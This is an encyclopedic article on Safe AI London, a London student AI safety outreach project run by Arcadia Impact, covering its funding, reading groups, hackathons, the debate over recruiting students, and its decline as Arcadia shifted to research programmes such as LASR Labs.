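# Safe AI London (SAIL): AI safety programmes for London university students

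## London's student groups and the founding of Safe AI London, 2022–2023

Safe AI London (SAIL) is a community project that introduces students and young professionals in London to AI safety and helps them pursue careers in it. Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, started and runs it. SAIL mainly ran reading groups, hackathons and talks, and recruited mostly at Imperial College London and University College London (UCL). By about 2025 it had become mainly a website and a newsletter, Arcadia's co-director Joe Hardie told Gergő Gaspar of the Field Building Blog.

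AI safety is research and policy work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical, such as work on the "alignment problem" of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Some concerns governance, which covers the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI. Field-building means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them with one another. Field-builders recruit students, run courses and book rooms, but leave the research to others.

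Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Its followers favour problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Arcadia's mission statement in Idealist's *Arcadia Impact* uses the same criteria. Many in the movement concluded that the risks of advanced AI met these criteria, so EA student groups, which also deal with global health and animal welfare, were an early base for AI safety activity at universities.

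### What London students already had

Imperial's EA group was the most active. In early 2022 it ran a weekly discussion of AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, most of them master's and doctoral students in computing or AI. In February it held a research retreat where 11 members worked on entries for a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would equally satisfy its trainers. The group also hosted a seminar series with speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and gave away more than 100 books, many to postgraduates.

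Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student who helped direct the group, also brought long-term AI risk into Imperial's teaching with a lecture in the AI ethics module. Ward co-hosted a London social evening for alignment researchers. In their invitation on Luma, *Paperclip Club (AI Safety Meetup)*, the hosts described the local scene as "small but growing".

Imperial's numbers were modest compared with those elsewhere. In the same months, 33 people at Georgia Tech and about 60 at Oxford took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory curriculum first written in 2021. Imperial's group read research papers instead. That probably suited its audience, since doctoral students in AI can follow a paper and may be looking for a thesis topic, but papers are a difficult introduction for a second-year undergraduate.

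Much less is recorded about the rest of London. In 2022, one organiser counted 16 university groups worldwide with significant AI safety activity, of which only two were in London, at Imperial and the London School of Economics (LSE). The absence of UCL and King's College London is weak evidence that they had no such groups, because the organiser counted only groups they already knew about.

King's had a reading group on AI ethics, which overlaps with AI safety but puts less weight on the dangers of future systems. Jazon Szabo and Mackenzie Jorgensen, two doctoral students at the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), started it online in spring 2021 to discuss AI and its effects on society across disciplines. They recall in STAI CDT's *AI Ethics Q&A with Jazon Szabo and Mackenzie Jorgensen* that the group grew in autumn 2022, when it began meeting in person and admitted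 students from other departments and nearby universities. At UCL, the EA group's documented contribution was starting an office.

### London EA Hub and its office

As a student at Sussex University in Brighton, Hardie started an EA group while still quite new to the movement, and met a few people through it who wanted to do community building full-time after graduating. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was offering money for that kind of work. The team began informally and secured its first funding. Hardie told Gaspar that within a few months it had become "a real organisation". It was called London EA Hub, or LEAH.

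The team chose London because it saw many able students there and few people organising for them. When Arcadia Impact later announced its change of name, it said that Imperial, UCL, King's and LSE had over 114,000 students in total, that all four ranked among the world's top 50 universities, and that their EA groups had "historically lacked consistent organiser capacity" compared with similar universities. Imperial had a programme in early 2022, but it relied on doctoral students who also had theses to write. A paid team can stay after student organisers graduate. Even with that team in place, the overview *EA Landscape in the UK* counted only about 20 volunteer organisers across London's four university groups.

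So the new organisation mentored student organisers, encouraged the groups to work together and ran retreats for them. Arcadia reported that in about its first year the groups reached hundreds of students and drew more than 200 applications to reading groups. These self-reported figures count applicants rather than people who finished, and they include EA reading groups of every kind, so they don't measure interest in AI safety.

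London EA Hub is separate from the similarly named EA London, an older organisation. EA London dates from March 2012 and became Effective Altruism UK in 2022, according to the history in *EA London update*. In an early appeal for money, *Effective Altruism London*, EA London's organisers said they had helped to start groups at three London universities.

The office that UCL's EA group had started became the LEAH Coworking Space, with help from Hardie's team. It opened in 2022 and moved in May 2023 to premises with 25 desks near Farringdon station, according to the team's funding appeal, Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space*. Although a student group had started it, professionals made about 81 per cent of the visits, postgraduates 10 per cent and undergraduates 9 per cent. The space gave students a venue, since the team could hold reading groups and weekend events there without hiring a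 room.

London EA Hub (LEAH) renamed itself Arcadia Impact in late 2023 or early 2024. Its office kept the name LEAH until about the start of 2026, when it became the Impact First Coworking Space. "LEAH" can therefore mean either the organisation or its office in documents from 2022 and 2023, but only the office in later ones.

### The grants of 2022 and 2023

Open Philanthropy was the main funder. Its first grant was $445,000 to London EA Hub, which Open Philanthropy said was for supporting EA groups at LSE, King's, Imperial and UCL and running a coworking space for people on EA-related projects. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy largely distributed, dates the grant to November 2022 in its grants list entry, *London Effective Altruism Hub*. Good Ventures lists the grant's aim as growing "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy refers to people focused on reducing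 global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters on the scale of a severe pandemic or an AI catastrophe. The Good Ventures wording is probably older, since Open Philanthropy also used the catastrophic-risk wording for the next grant.

The next grant, in November 2023, was for £318,410, then worth $405,254. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* lists the same four universities and again includes the coworking space, but the money was now for "effective altruism and AI safety groups". The description a year earlier had not mentioned AI safety.

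Neither description mentions SAIL, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the grant was for the office and how much for the universities. Arcadia's accounts give a rough idea of the split. It spent £140,090 on the office, excluding salaries, in the year to about mid-2024, which is equal to 44 per cent of the 2023 grant. If the grant was meant to last a year (its length is not stated) and paid for the office in full, under £180,000 was left for staff and for student work, including SAIL, at four universities. Open Philanthropy's description of a larger grant in October 2024 does name SAIL.

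### When SAIL began, and who began it

SAIL was most likely founded in 2023, though a small start in late 2022 remains possible. Arcadia gave no founding date in its announcement, and Hardie told Gaspar only that "we originally started SAIL a few years ago". The announcement dates from the turn of 2023–24, since it lists a job deadline of 19 January and places the office move of May 2023 about eight and a half months in the past. By then SAIL had a name and a list of activities, including technical and governance reading groups, research sprints and retreats, and Arcadia was advertising for a Head of AI Safety to lead it, which suggests the project was more than a few weeks old. The November 2022 grant covered only EA groups and an office, which makes a 2022 start less likely.

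The "we" in Hardie's sentence is the team behind London EA Hub, and Hardie did not single out a founder. Nothing in the record indicates that SAIL began as a members' society that Arcadia Impact later took on, although the organisers of a later event called it "a community group run by Arcadia Impact" in Safe AI London's *Hackathon*. There is also no documented link between Imperial's 2022 paper group and SAIL, although both looked for people in the same computing department.

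Arcadia did not explain why it gave AI safety a separate name when the team already supported EA groups on the same campuses. Organisers elsewhere used a separate name because a typical computer science student would not connect "effective altruism" with computers. At Georgia Tech, about 30 of the 33 people on the AI safety course had no previous contact with the university's EA group. SAIL's recruiting fits this reasoning, since its outreach went to technical courses at Imperial and UCL, which Arcadia chose for their concentration of students in computer science and related subjects.

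SAIL was therefore narrower in scope than the grant that probably helped to pay for it. The 2023 grant was for groups at four universities. Arcadia worked with EA groups at all four, but named only two of the universities for SAIL's outreach. Students at King's and LSE could presumably still attend SAIL's events, since Arcadia described SAIL as being for individuals in London generally.

### Other organisations with similar names

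Several other bodies have names or initials similar to SAIL's, including a research group in Imperial's Department of Computing that also goes by SAIL. The group takes doctoral students, according to its *PhD Opportunities*, and was using the name by 2019, when it welcomed three new students in *Three new PhD students join the group!* An Imperial computing student who heard of "SAIL" in 2023 could easily have thought of the research group first.

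All three of those new students came through the Safe and Trusted AI doctoral centre (STAI CDT), which King's and Imperial lead together. The centre offers a four-year PhD programme and describes its speciality as symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and reasoning in an explicit language so that people can check a system's behaviour against a formal model. It has no known link to Arcadia.

The London AI Safety Hub was also a separate project from SAIL. A web forum user who had suggested the Hub to someone looking for a London community later found SAIL's website, safeailondon.org, and was unsure whether the two were the same project. A reply said they were not. The exchange shows that the website was already public, but it is undated, so it does not help establish when SAIL began. Alignment Ecosystem Development's community directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, also lists a meetup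 called AI Safety London and a Swiss student group, Safe AI Lausanne, whose initials are also SAIL.

SAIL is most easily confused with the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity with a research office in Shoreditch. Open Charities' *Safe Ai London Ltd* lists LISA's registered name as Safe AI London Ltd, so a search for "Safe AI London" among registered charities finds LISA. SAIL later held the opening evening of a hackathon at LISA's office, which probably added to the confusion. The two were funded separately. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* describes a grant of £640,000 over two years for LISA's own coworking space.

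LISA opened in September 2023, at about the time SAIL was taking shape, and a reader of Arcadia's announcement asked which of the two to recommend to a friend. Arcadia replied that they had no official connection and had not worked together on any project. It said its own events were for students and young professionals who had not yet encountered the arguments for AI safety or met people who work on it, while LISA was more for those already doing relevant research. Most people at the LEAH office came as individuals and worked on many causes, while LISA's office housed whole organisations and training programmes.

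LISA's founders made much the same division. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues described a centre for professional AI safety projects that would give desks mainly to people with a track record of good research or a convincing reference. Their main concern was researchers who had finished a training programme or a relevant doctorate and still could not find a post. SAIL sought people several years earlier in their careers. The division was less clear for the offices than for the events, and by about 2025 Hardie was telling Gaspar that LEAH and LISA had "a lot of overlap" in their users and focus.

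## What Safe AI London offered students, 2023–2024

Arcadia Impact listed five activities for SAIL at the turn of 2023–24: outreach to technical courses, reading groups and talks, machine-learning training, a chance to try research, and socials and retreats. A student would have encountered them in roughly that order. Some were SAIL's own events, and others were programmes it encouraged people to apply to. Arcadia's list is the only evidence for several of them, so it is a better guide to what the team intended than to what it did.

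### Outreach and reading groups

SAIL did its outreach at Imperial and UCL, which Arcadia said both ranked in the world's top 25 for computer science. Arcadia did not describe the outreach methods. Organisers elsewhere relied mostly on university mailing lists, and organisers at Georgia Tech also gave a free book about AI risk to anyone who filled in a one-minute form.

Students who responded could join a reading group. Hardie told Gaspar that SAIL's groups met in person and that some of them followed the technical and governance versions of the course from BlueDot Impact, the training organisation that took over AGI Safety Fundamentals. Only a handful of university groups anywhere had offered a governance programme in 2022, so London students more interested in law or policy than in code had an unusual option.

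A reading group is a course of weekly discussions about set texts. In the 2022 format of AGI Safety Fundamentals, four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises at home. The semester-long course covered the basics of machine learning and the argument that advanced AI could threaten human survival, then technical proposals such as reward modelling (training a second model to predict what people would approve of) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). It also covered careers. Participants needed no background in computer science, and facilitators had a written guide.

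The format costs little money but takes many hours to run. A hypothetical intake of 30 students would make five groups of six, or up to eight groups of about four. At an hour and a half per group, that is 7.5 to 12 hours of facilitated discussion a week, plus the time spent booking rooms and following up with absentees. If each facilitator takes two groups, the course needs three or four facilitators who know the readings.

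When organisers from 13 university groups shared their experiences, they voted nine to two for having participants read during the session, because many did not do the reading beforehand. This requires longer meetings or fewer texts.

Hardie did not tell Gaspar how many people took SAIL's courses. In *AI Safety Fundamentals*, Walker published notes from taking part in a weekly group at Imperial that worked through the course's readings. SAIL may have run the group, but Walker did not name the organiser, and students could equally have run it themselves.

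### Training and a first try at research

For machine learning, Arcadia offered students either training programmes or encouragement to apply to outside ones such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. James Fox, one of LISA's founders, describes ARENA as a four- to five-week machine-learning bootcamp with a focus on AI safety. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists it among the programmes hosted at LISA's office in London. But a bootcamp that long is hard to fit into a university term, so most undergraduates would have had to wait until the summer or after graduation.

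The organisers from the 13 groups disagreed about whether such bootcamps demand too much of students, and those who favoured running them warned that somebody has to be good enough to help participants debug their code. For a team as small as SAIL's, referring students elsewhere rather than running its own bootcamp was probably the sensible default.

Arcadia named three research routes: MATS, MARS London and research sprints. MATS describes itself as a research and educational seminar programme that connects "talented scholars with top mentors" in alignment, interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), governance and security. SAIL's role was to put students in touch with MATS.

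MARS London is harder to identify. MARS is a mentored research programme that the Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs for students and early-career researchers. In 2025, participants spent a week together in Cambridge in July, then worked remotely for roughly 8 to 15 hours a week until late September, meeting regularly with a mentor. The Hub's call for that round did not mention a London edition or a role for Arcadia Impact. In 2026, the in-person week moved to Oxford.

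The name MARS London suggests a London branch of the Cambridge programme, but the only known reference to MARS London is in Arcadia's announcement. It is unclear who ran it or whether it took place. Arcadia's later research programme, LASR Labs, continued a different project, AI Safety Hub Labs, so it does not resolve either question.

Socials and retreats come last on Arcadia's list, and there is no known account of a specific SAIL retreat. They may matter more than their position suggests. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and met Redwood's chief executive at one of the group's retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed. This is almost exactly the route SAIL intended for its students, but it is a single success story, chosen by a grantmaker to support an argument.

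### Two hackathons with Apart Research

The sprints are better documented. Apart Research, which mentors new researchers and organises hackathons, ran at least two with SAIL at LISA's office. At these two, participants heard a keynote at 5pm on Friday and formed teams, worked from 10am to 10pm on Saturday and Sunday, and submitted a project to the judges on Sunday. People could come alone and find a team there. SAIL provided snacks and dinner on all three days, and prizes went up to $1,000.

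At one hackathon, Safe AI London asked teams to build interactive demonstrations of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, for policymakers, researchers and the public. The invitation is undated, but the event was probably held on 23–25 August 2024, the same weekend as Apart's Berkeley edition.

In the other hackathon, entrants had to propose a start-up that would make AI safer. Samuel Ratnam, Justin Olive and Joe Hardie hosted it for Safe AI London, and Esben Kran, Apart's co-director, gave a keynote. Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024) reported the results on 13 September in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* They wrote that the event took place on a weekend two weeks earlier, which suggests 30 August to 1 September. If the dates for both hackathons are right, SAIL ran them on consecutive weekends.

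Entrants wrote a four-page report explaining the problem, why their solution would work and what risks it carried, and included any experiments they had run. Across all sites, Apart had 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries, according to *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*. In one featured project, Artem Grigor of UCL proposed giving AI models cryptographic identities so that others could trace their outputs. Kran liked the idea but wondered whether a malicious actor could forge the identity. It is unclear whether Grigor worked from LISA.

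The London event page shows nine attendees, the only attendance count known for any SAIL event. That is a small number for a city with Imperial and UCL, but late August is a bad time to find students, and founding a company is a lot to ask of someone who has just finished an introductory course. The count doesn't show how popular the reading groups were.

### The Head of AI Safety post

In January 2024, Arcadia was hiring a Head of AI Safety to lead SAIL's reading groups, hackathons and machine-learning programmes, and to design new programmes for more advanced students. It wanted someone who already knew the ideas well and could work independently. It also advertised a parallel post, Head of Groups, for the EA side of its university work.

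One employee could facilitate a few reading groups a week but not eight, and would still have had to arrange talks, training and retreats, so the plan must have relied on volunteers or on the rest of Arcadia's staff. Arcadia did not publicly record who took the post. Olive and Ratnam hosted the start-up hackathon later that year, and either could have held the post, but the event page lists no job titles.

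### Evidence that student programmes change careers

Supporters of this kind of work argue that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for a whole career nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) makes this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* and adds that it depends on how easily such efforts change what people do.

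Georgia Tech's 2022 course is one of the few with figures. Of its 33 participants, about 15 (45 per cent) planned to work in AI safety afterwards. This is weak evidence of what the course achieved, because some participants already knew about AI safety from videos or online forums and may have arrived with the plan. People who give up four hours a week for a term are also likely to be unusually interested already. And it is easy to state a plan, especially to the people who have just taught you.

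There is no comparison group. An oversubscribed course could create one by allocating places by lottery and following up both the students who got in and those who did not. If 10 of 33 applicants who missed out also went on to plan a career in AI safety, the course would have added about five people rather than fifteen. A follow-up some years later would be better still, since it could count jobs rather than plans.

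A second piece of evidence comes from people further on in their careers. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite Coefficient Giving's own 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were "the single most common career influence". Respondents named, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 25 per cent listed a university group, 20 per cent listed 80,000 Hours (a careers advice organisation) and 12 per cent listed EA conferences.

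The original claim is narrower than the version Chin and Rodskog give. University groups ranked first only among the programmes and organisations that the grantmaker's team was funding, and respondents could also name other influences, such as a partner or their own curiosity. Some respondents were promising newcomers not yet working in the field. Many of the rest were probably students when the typical university group was an EA group, so the 25 per cent doesn't measure the effect of AI safety courses specifically.

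A bigger problem with using the survey to justify a project like SAIL is that it covered only people who had entered the field, or looked likely to, and asked how they got there. It left out students who took part in a reading group and then went into banking. A quarter of the field could therefore credit university groups even if only one participant in a hundred ever changed course. The team also ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, which is a reason for some caution, though asking about influences without prompting was a good way to avoid leading people.

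So many survey respondents named a student group unprompted that it is hard to argue these groups have no effect. Hardie told Gaspar that many applicants to LASR Labs had previously done something like the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading group, which hints at a similar effect in London. Hardie did not say who ran those groups, or whether the applicants would have applied without them.

### Objections to recruiting students

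Organisers have worried from early on that even a programme that changes careers could do harm by giving students a poor first impression of the field, because it is easy to talk about AI catastrophe in a way that sounds absurd. Advice from 2022 was to start small, to try out a talk or mass email on a colleague first, and to leave the phrase "existential risk" out of publicity. Later, the organisers from the 13 groups agreed almost unanimously that advertising should mention catastrophic risks, though most opposed sharing their gloomiest views in full. Arcadia's wording for SAIL refers to careers that "reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence" but does not indicate how severe those risks might be.

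The Coefficient Giving grantmaker accepts that poor outreach can misrepresent the ideas and alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, but thinks that thoughtful and well-informed organisers will do much more good than harm. This is a personal judgement about the field as a whole, and it does not show whether a particular volunteer is thoughtful and well informed.

A more serious objection is that these programmes may supply staff to the companies that build more capable AI. A student who learns machine learning to make AI safe can use the same skills to make it more powerful, for a much higher salary. Commenters on the grantmaker's essay replied that safety can gain ground even if half the graduates go into capabilities work. In their example, 10,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme that adds 500 people to each side lowers the ratio from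 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. A commenter from MATS added that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

This argument works only if the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters. Someone who thinks that 500 extra capabilities researchers would bring dangerous systems closer will not be reassured by 500 extra safety researchers, who may need more time than they now have. The MATS figures also don't transfer easily to SAIL. People who get into MATS have usually shown some commitment to AI safety already, unlike a computing student in a first reading group. Nobody has published what SAIL's participants went on to do.

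Another commenter suggested judging programmes by where they send people. In this view, programmes are likely to do harm if they funnel recruits into places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and likely to do good if they help others understand the situation. SAIL is hard to classify this way. It pointed students towards independent training and research programmes, but Arcadia also cited the London offices of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the city's appeal. All three companies employ safety researchers and build frontier systems.

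Some critics go further and argue that earlier efforts to draw attention to AI risk helped create those companies. The grantmaker replies that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the whole movement concerned with AI risk as a benefit. It adds that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that a student programme can hardly speed up its development. The second point is the stronger one for SAIL, because Imperial's computing students would have known that AI companies were hiring without joining a reading group.

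The remaining difficulty is that beginners may not have enough time to become useful researchers. One commenter estimated that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The commenter would therefore put less effort into beginners. The grantmaker replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students, and conceded the point mainly for school pupils. SAIL's participants had a little longer than today's beginners. A second-year student on a three-year degree who joined a group in autumn 2023 would have graduated in summer 2025.

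## Why the courses stopped and what Arcadia Impact ran instead, 2024–2026

In October 2024, a few weeks after SAIL's two hackathons, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,256,600 to Arcadia Impact, nearly four times the previous year's. The money was for the LEAH office, EA groups in London and "AI safety community building projects". Open Philanthropy named two of those projects, SAIL and London AI Safety Research Labs (LASR Labs), but did not say how much either would get.

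Within months SAIL was barely running. Hardie told Gaspar that it "mainly exists as a website and newsletter" and that Arcadia had done less with it than it would have liked "over the last year or so". The interview is undated, but it probably took place between February and the summer of 2025, because Hardie mentioned interns who would start "this summer" and referred to Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025.

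Counting back a year puts the start of the slowdown at around the first half of 2024, before the grant. The little that Arcadia Impact published about its reading groups fits this. In its 2024 appeal for the office, Arcadia reported that LEAH had hosted around 11 reading-group cohorts over the previous year, including some in-person AI Safety Fundamentals groups. It did not say which of the 11 belonged to SAIL, and there is no record of a later AI safety reading group at the office. The hackathons came afterwards, but SAIL shared the work on them with Apart Research.

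### Why Arcadia put its staff elsewhere

Hardie said the team had been focusing on other projects, and the staff list supports this. Arcadia had seven full-time employees. Erin Robertson, the other co-director, and a colleague worked mostly on LASR Labs, while Hardie handled operations. One person each led the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, the AI Governance Taskforce and the Orion AI Governance Initiative. The seventh supported student groups and ran Impact Research Groups, a student research programme. Hardie assigned nobody to SAIL, although Arcadia had advertised about a year earlier for a Head of AI Safety to lead it. Justin, who ran the engineering taskforce, was presumably Justin Olive, one of the hosts of SAIL's start-up hackathon.

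A general shortage of money is a less likely explanation, because Hardie put Arcadia's core budget for the year at about $1.6 million, very close to the dollar value of the October grant. But funders had sometimes given less than Arcadia asked for on particular items. Hardie did not say which items, so SAIL could have been one of them.

Hardie also described a wider change in whom Arcadia was trying to reach. A few years earlier, AI safety had been a niche subject with little media attention. After ChatGPT and similar systems made AI's abilities obvious, more experienced professionals wanted to contribute, and Arcadia added programmes for them. Hardie described this as an expansion and said Arcadia still wanted to support students.

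This explains why professionals had become easier to recruit, but it is a weak reason to do less for beginners, since the same publicity reached students too. Hardie said that "quite a lot of interest" still came from people who found SAIL's website. Gaspar raised a better reason in the interview, which is that AI safety has too few experienced people to manage the newcomers. An engineer with ten years' experience may be able to supervise others fairly soon, whereas a second-year undergraduate will need supervision for some time. If the field lacks managers, a small team can reasonably assign its next hire to a programme for engineers.

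Funding may also have encouraged Arcadia Impact to favour research programmes over SAIL. Hardie advised other organisers to lead their reports to grantmakers with their most impressive results. A research programme can produce a conference paper within a year, whereas any effect of a reading group on careers may take several years to appear. Hardie did not give this as a reason for neglecting SAIL, but an organisation that depends mainly on one funder has to consider what results it will be able to report.

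### The programmes that took the staff's time

LASR Labs is the furthest from an introductory course. It is for people who hope to join a technical AI safety team within about a year. Participants work full-time in LISA's office in teams of three or four. An experienced researcher supervises each team, which writes an academic-style paper and a blog post. Participants begin by judging which of several possible projects are promising, a skill LASR Labs considers hard to acquire.

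The topics require a good deal of prior knowledge. According to LASR Labs, they include interpretability, evaluation awareness (whether a model can detect that it is being tested) and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. Supervisors have tended to come from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, the safety organisation Apollo Research and leading British universities.

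Hardie told Gaspar that about 500 people applied for one round in 2025. Arcadia looked first at CVs and short written answers, then set a coding test and interviewed the remaining candidates. A few participants were still undergraduates, but most had more experience, and some had finished doctorates or worked for several years as software engineers. For the round starting in January 2027, LASR is offering £15,000 for 13 weeks, up from £11,000 for a summer 2026 round of the same length. It also pays for flights, so it can recruit well beyond London.

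Half the papers from LASR's spring 2025 cohort got into NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and one earned an oral presentation. This is good evidence of quality because the conference's reviewers had no stake in the programme, although the number of papers was small.

The other result, reported in LASR Labs' call for the January 2027 round, is that 90 per cent of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include the AI Security Institute, Apollo, OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities evaluation team and Coefficient Giving, Arcadia's main funder. This figure is much harder to interpret, because many alumni would probably have found work in the field anyway, perhaps a year later or in a less suitable post. Hardie said that applicants typically had a good understanding of AI safety and were already fairly motivated by it, and LASR chose a small share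 of them. LASR has not published a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

The AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET) recruits experienced engineers around the world for practical work, mostly on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Its first project was contributing to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source software for running such tests, and the two organisations have continued to work together on it. Hardie called ASET entry-level only in the sense that its engineers were new to AI safety. Many were senior in their own profession but had never worked on evaluations. Arcadia filled the first round largely by inviting people it already knew, so students outside its network had little chance of hearing about it.

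The AI Governance Taskforce is a similar programme for policy research. Experienced professionals who want to move into AI governance work remotely in teams of four for 12 weeks, alongside their jobs. A member of Arcadia's staff leads each team, and recognised experts contribute. The teams produce a paper and a blog post.

ASET is remote-first and the Governance Taskforce is fully remote, quite a change for an organisation that began because London's students had too few organisers. In its announcement at the turn of 2023–24, Arcadia Impact said it helped "individuals in London" to use their careers well. By February 2026, the opening line of its home page referred to "people and organisations" and did not mention London.

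### What a student in London could still join

Orion, Arcadia's main AI safety offer to students, was only for those interested in policy. Its AI Policy Accelerator began with a full-time week in person, followed by a two-week project. The course covered how AI works, including some of the mathematics, as well as chips, supply chains and approaches to regulation. Hardie thought policy students rarely got this technical grounding elsewhere. Orion also paired students with governance professionals as mentors, and in summer 2025 it planned to place two interns at think tanks.

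Orion's public events required much less of attendees. The Orion AI Governance Initiative advertised its *Panel Discussion on the Governance of Frontier AI*, an evening event at Newspeak House in east London, as requiring no prior expertise. The speakers included a policy adviser from the campaign group ControlAI and a civil servant who had worked at the AI Safety Institute, and there was plenty of time to meet people before and after. The event page lists 95 attendees, compared with nine at SAIL's start-up hackathon. An evening of talks is far easier to attend than a whole weekend of work, so the difference is weak evidence of which project was better at recruiting. But 95 people is a respectable turnout for a discussion of AI regulation, and it suggests that demand for introductory events remained. The page gives no year, but the event probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026, because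 a co-host came from Impact First, an Arcadia project that was then new.

Arcadia ran Impact Research Groups, an eight-week part-time programme, for students who preferred research. It covered technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. Hardie said that one cohort had around 40 people, most of them undergraduates. If they had divided evenly among the five subjects, only about 16 would have worked on the two AI subjects.

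Mentors pitched project ideas at the start, and participants said which they preferred. Arcadia Impact's *Mentoring for IRG* describes teams of two to four who spend a first weekend learning research methods and then write a short paper, essay or report with their mentor's support. In autumn 2025 the work ran from late October to mid-December, and judges then awarded £2,000 to the best project. Participants had to attend only the opening weekend in person. Earlier teams studied the governance of companies building the most advanced AI, AI companies' use of personal data, and alternative proteins in China and South-East Asia.

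Hardie said that some graduates of the programme had found jobs in the subject they had worked on, and others had become organisers at their universities. Most were still studying, so it was too early to say much about their careers. Arcadia hoped they would move on to its more advanced programmes.

Gaspar asked whether so much effort made sense for people who might lose interest, when a reading group would take less. Hardie replied that students were "really excited about actually doing research" and that the research groups had been very popular, but that organisers were "still figuring out what works best". Popularity helps because students have to join a course to learn from it, but it doesn't show that they learn more or that more of them stay in the field.

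The research format needs more supervision than reading groups do. Forty students would form 10 to 20 project teams of two to four, but only seven to ten reading groups. Each mentor also needs research experience and a project that beginners can finish in two months. Because mentors come from outside Arcadia, the programme may still take less of Arcadia's staff time than a full set of reading groups would.

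The two formats also teach different things. Someone who spends eight weeks on data-sharing by AI companies may never come across the argument that advanced AI could escape human control, which a reading group would cover in its first few weeks. Arcadia looked for applicants who had already thought about the ideas and had a basic understanding of the subjects. Hardie said this was not a high bar, but SAIL's reading groups had been one place to get that understanding. The two formats would probably work best in sequence, with a short reading course first.

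A student group in Chicago has copied the format. UChicago EA's *Impact Research Groups* advertises a seven-week version with the same five subjects and much the same wording.

Arcadia also continued to support student societies. It helped London's universities run an introductory EA fellowship, and Hardie described its support for organisers as more hands-on than that of national and international mentoring schemes. Hardie said Arcadia would "love to support" AI safety societies, or even small events that students wanted to run themselves. He said the team was considering whether SAIL should help other people's groups instead of running its own courses.

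### SAIL and the student groups in 2026

Arcadia reorganised around the start of 2026. In an update on the office, Hardie wrote that Arcadia Impact had been working to "restructure and focus our core programmes on AI safety". Impact First, a new project within Arcadia for students and early-career professionals who want high-impact careers of any kind, took over the office. It seems to have taken over Impact Research Groups too. In January 2026 students could apply for an Impact First Research Fellowship that also lasted eight weeks, offered mentors and had a £2,000 prize.

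This left SAIL without an obvious place. SAIL had introduced beginners to AI safety, while Arcadia now had one project for beginners that covered several causes and a set of AI safety programmes mostly for people with experience. Orion was the exception among those programmes, but it was not aimed at, for example, a computing student at Imperial who wanted to understand technical AI safety.

Arcadia Impact's home page in February 2026 describes LASR Labs, the two taskforces, Orion and Impact First, but does not mention SAIL. This does not prove that SAIL had closed, since an organisation might well leave a dormant newsletter off its home page, and there is no known announcement of a closure. Hardie's 2025 interview is the last direct account of the project, and the hackathons of late summer 2024 are its last known events. It is not known whether anyone still maintains the website or sends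 the newsletter in late 2026.

Among student groups at the three universities where SAIL might have looked for members, the King's AI Reading Group most clearly covers AI safety. Its topics include AI safety and security, interpretability, governance and attacks on neural networks. Members present published papers or try out ideas for their own experiments, which makes the group more like Imperial's 2022 paper group than SAIL's introductory courses. It met online in 2025, and its contact person had addresses at both King's and Imperial, so students outside King's could probably join. Its last announcement was of a summer break in August 2025. It has no documented link to SAIL.

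All three universities also have general AI societies, which are easy to mistake for safety groups. Eight people voted in the UCL society's election in March 2026. In a statement published by Students' Union UCL, the winner said that AI spaces "can feel intimidating" and promised to make the society welcoming to every member. At Imperial, candidates to chair the AI society offered workshops, company-backed hackathons, talks from leading AI companies and a paper reading group, in a statement on the Imperial College Union site. They wanted the society to help members move into research, start-ups or jobs at top AI labs. The King's society charges £7 for membership and advertises workshops, prompt-engineering competitions and consulting projects with start-ups on its KCLSU page, *K.A.I. (King's AI society)*.

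None of these societies presents AI safety as its purpose, though any of them could discuss a paper on it, and Imperial's planned reading group would be a natural place to do so. There is no record of a dedicated AI safety society at UCL or Imperial in 2026, but small student groups leave few traces, so one could easily exist unrecorded.
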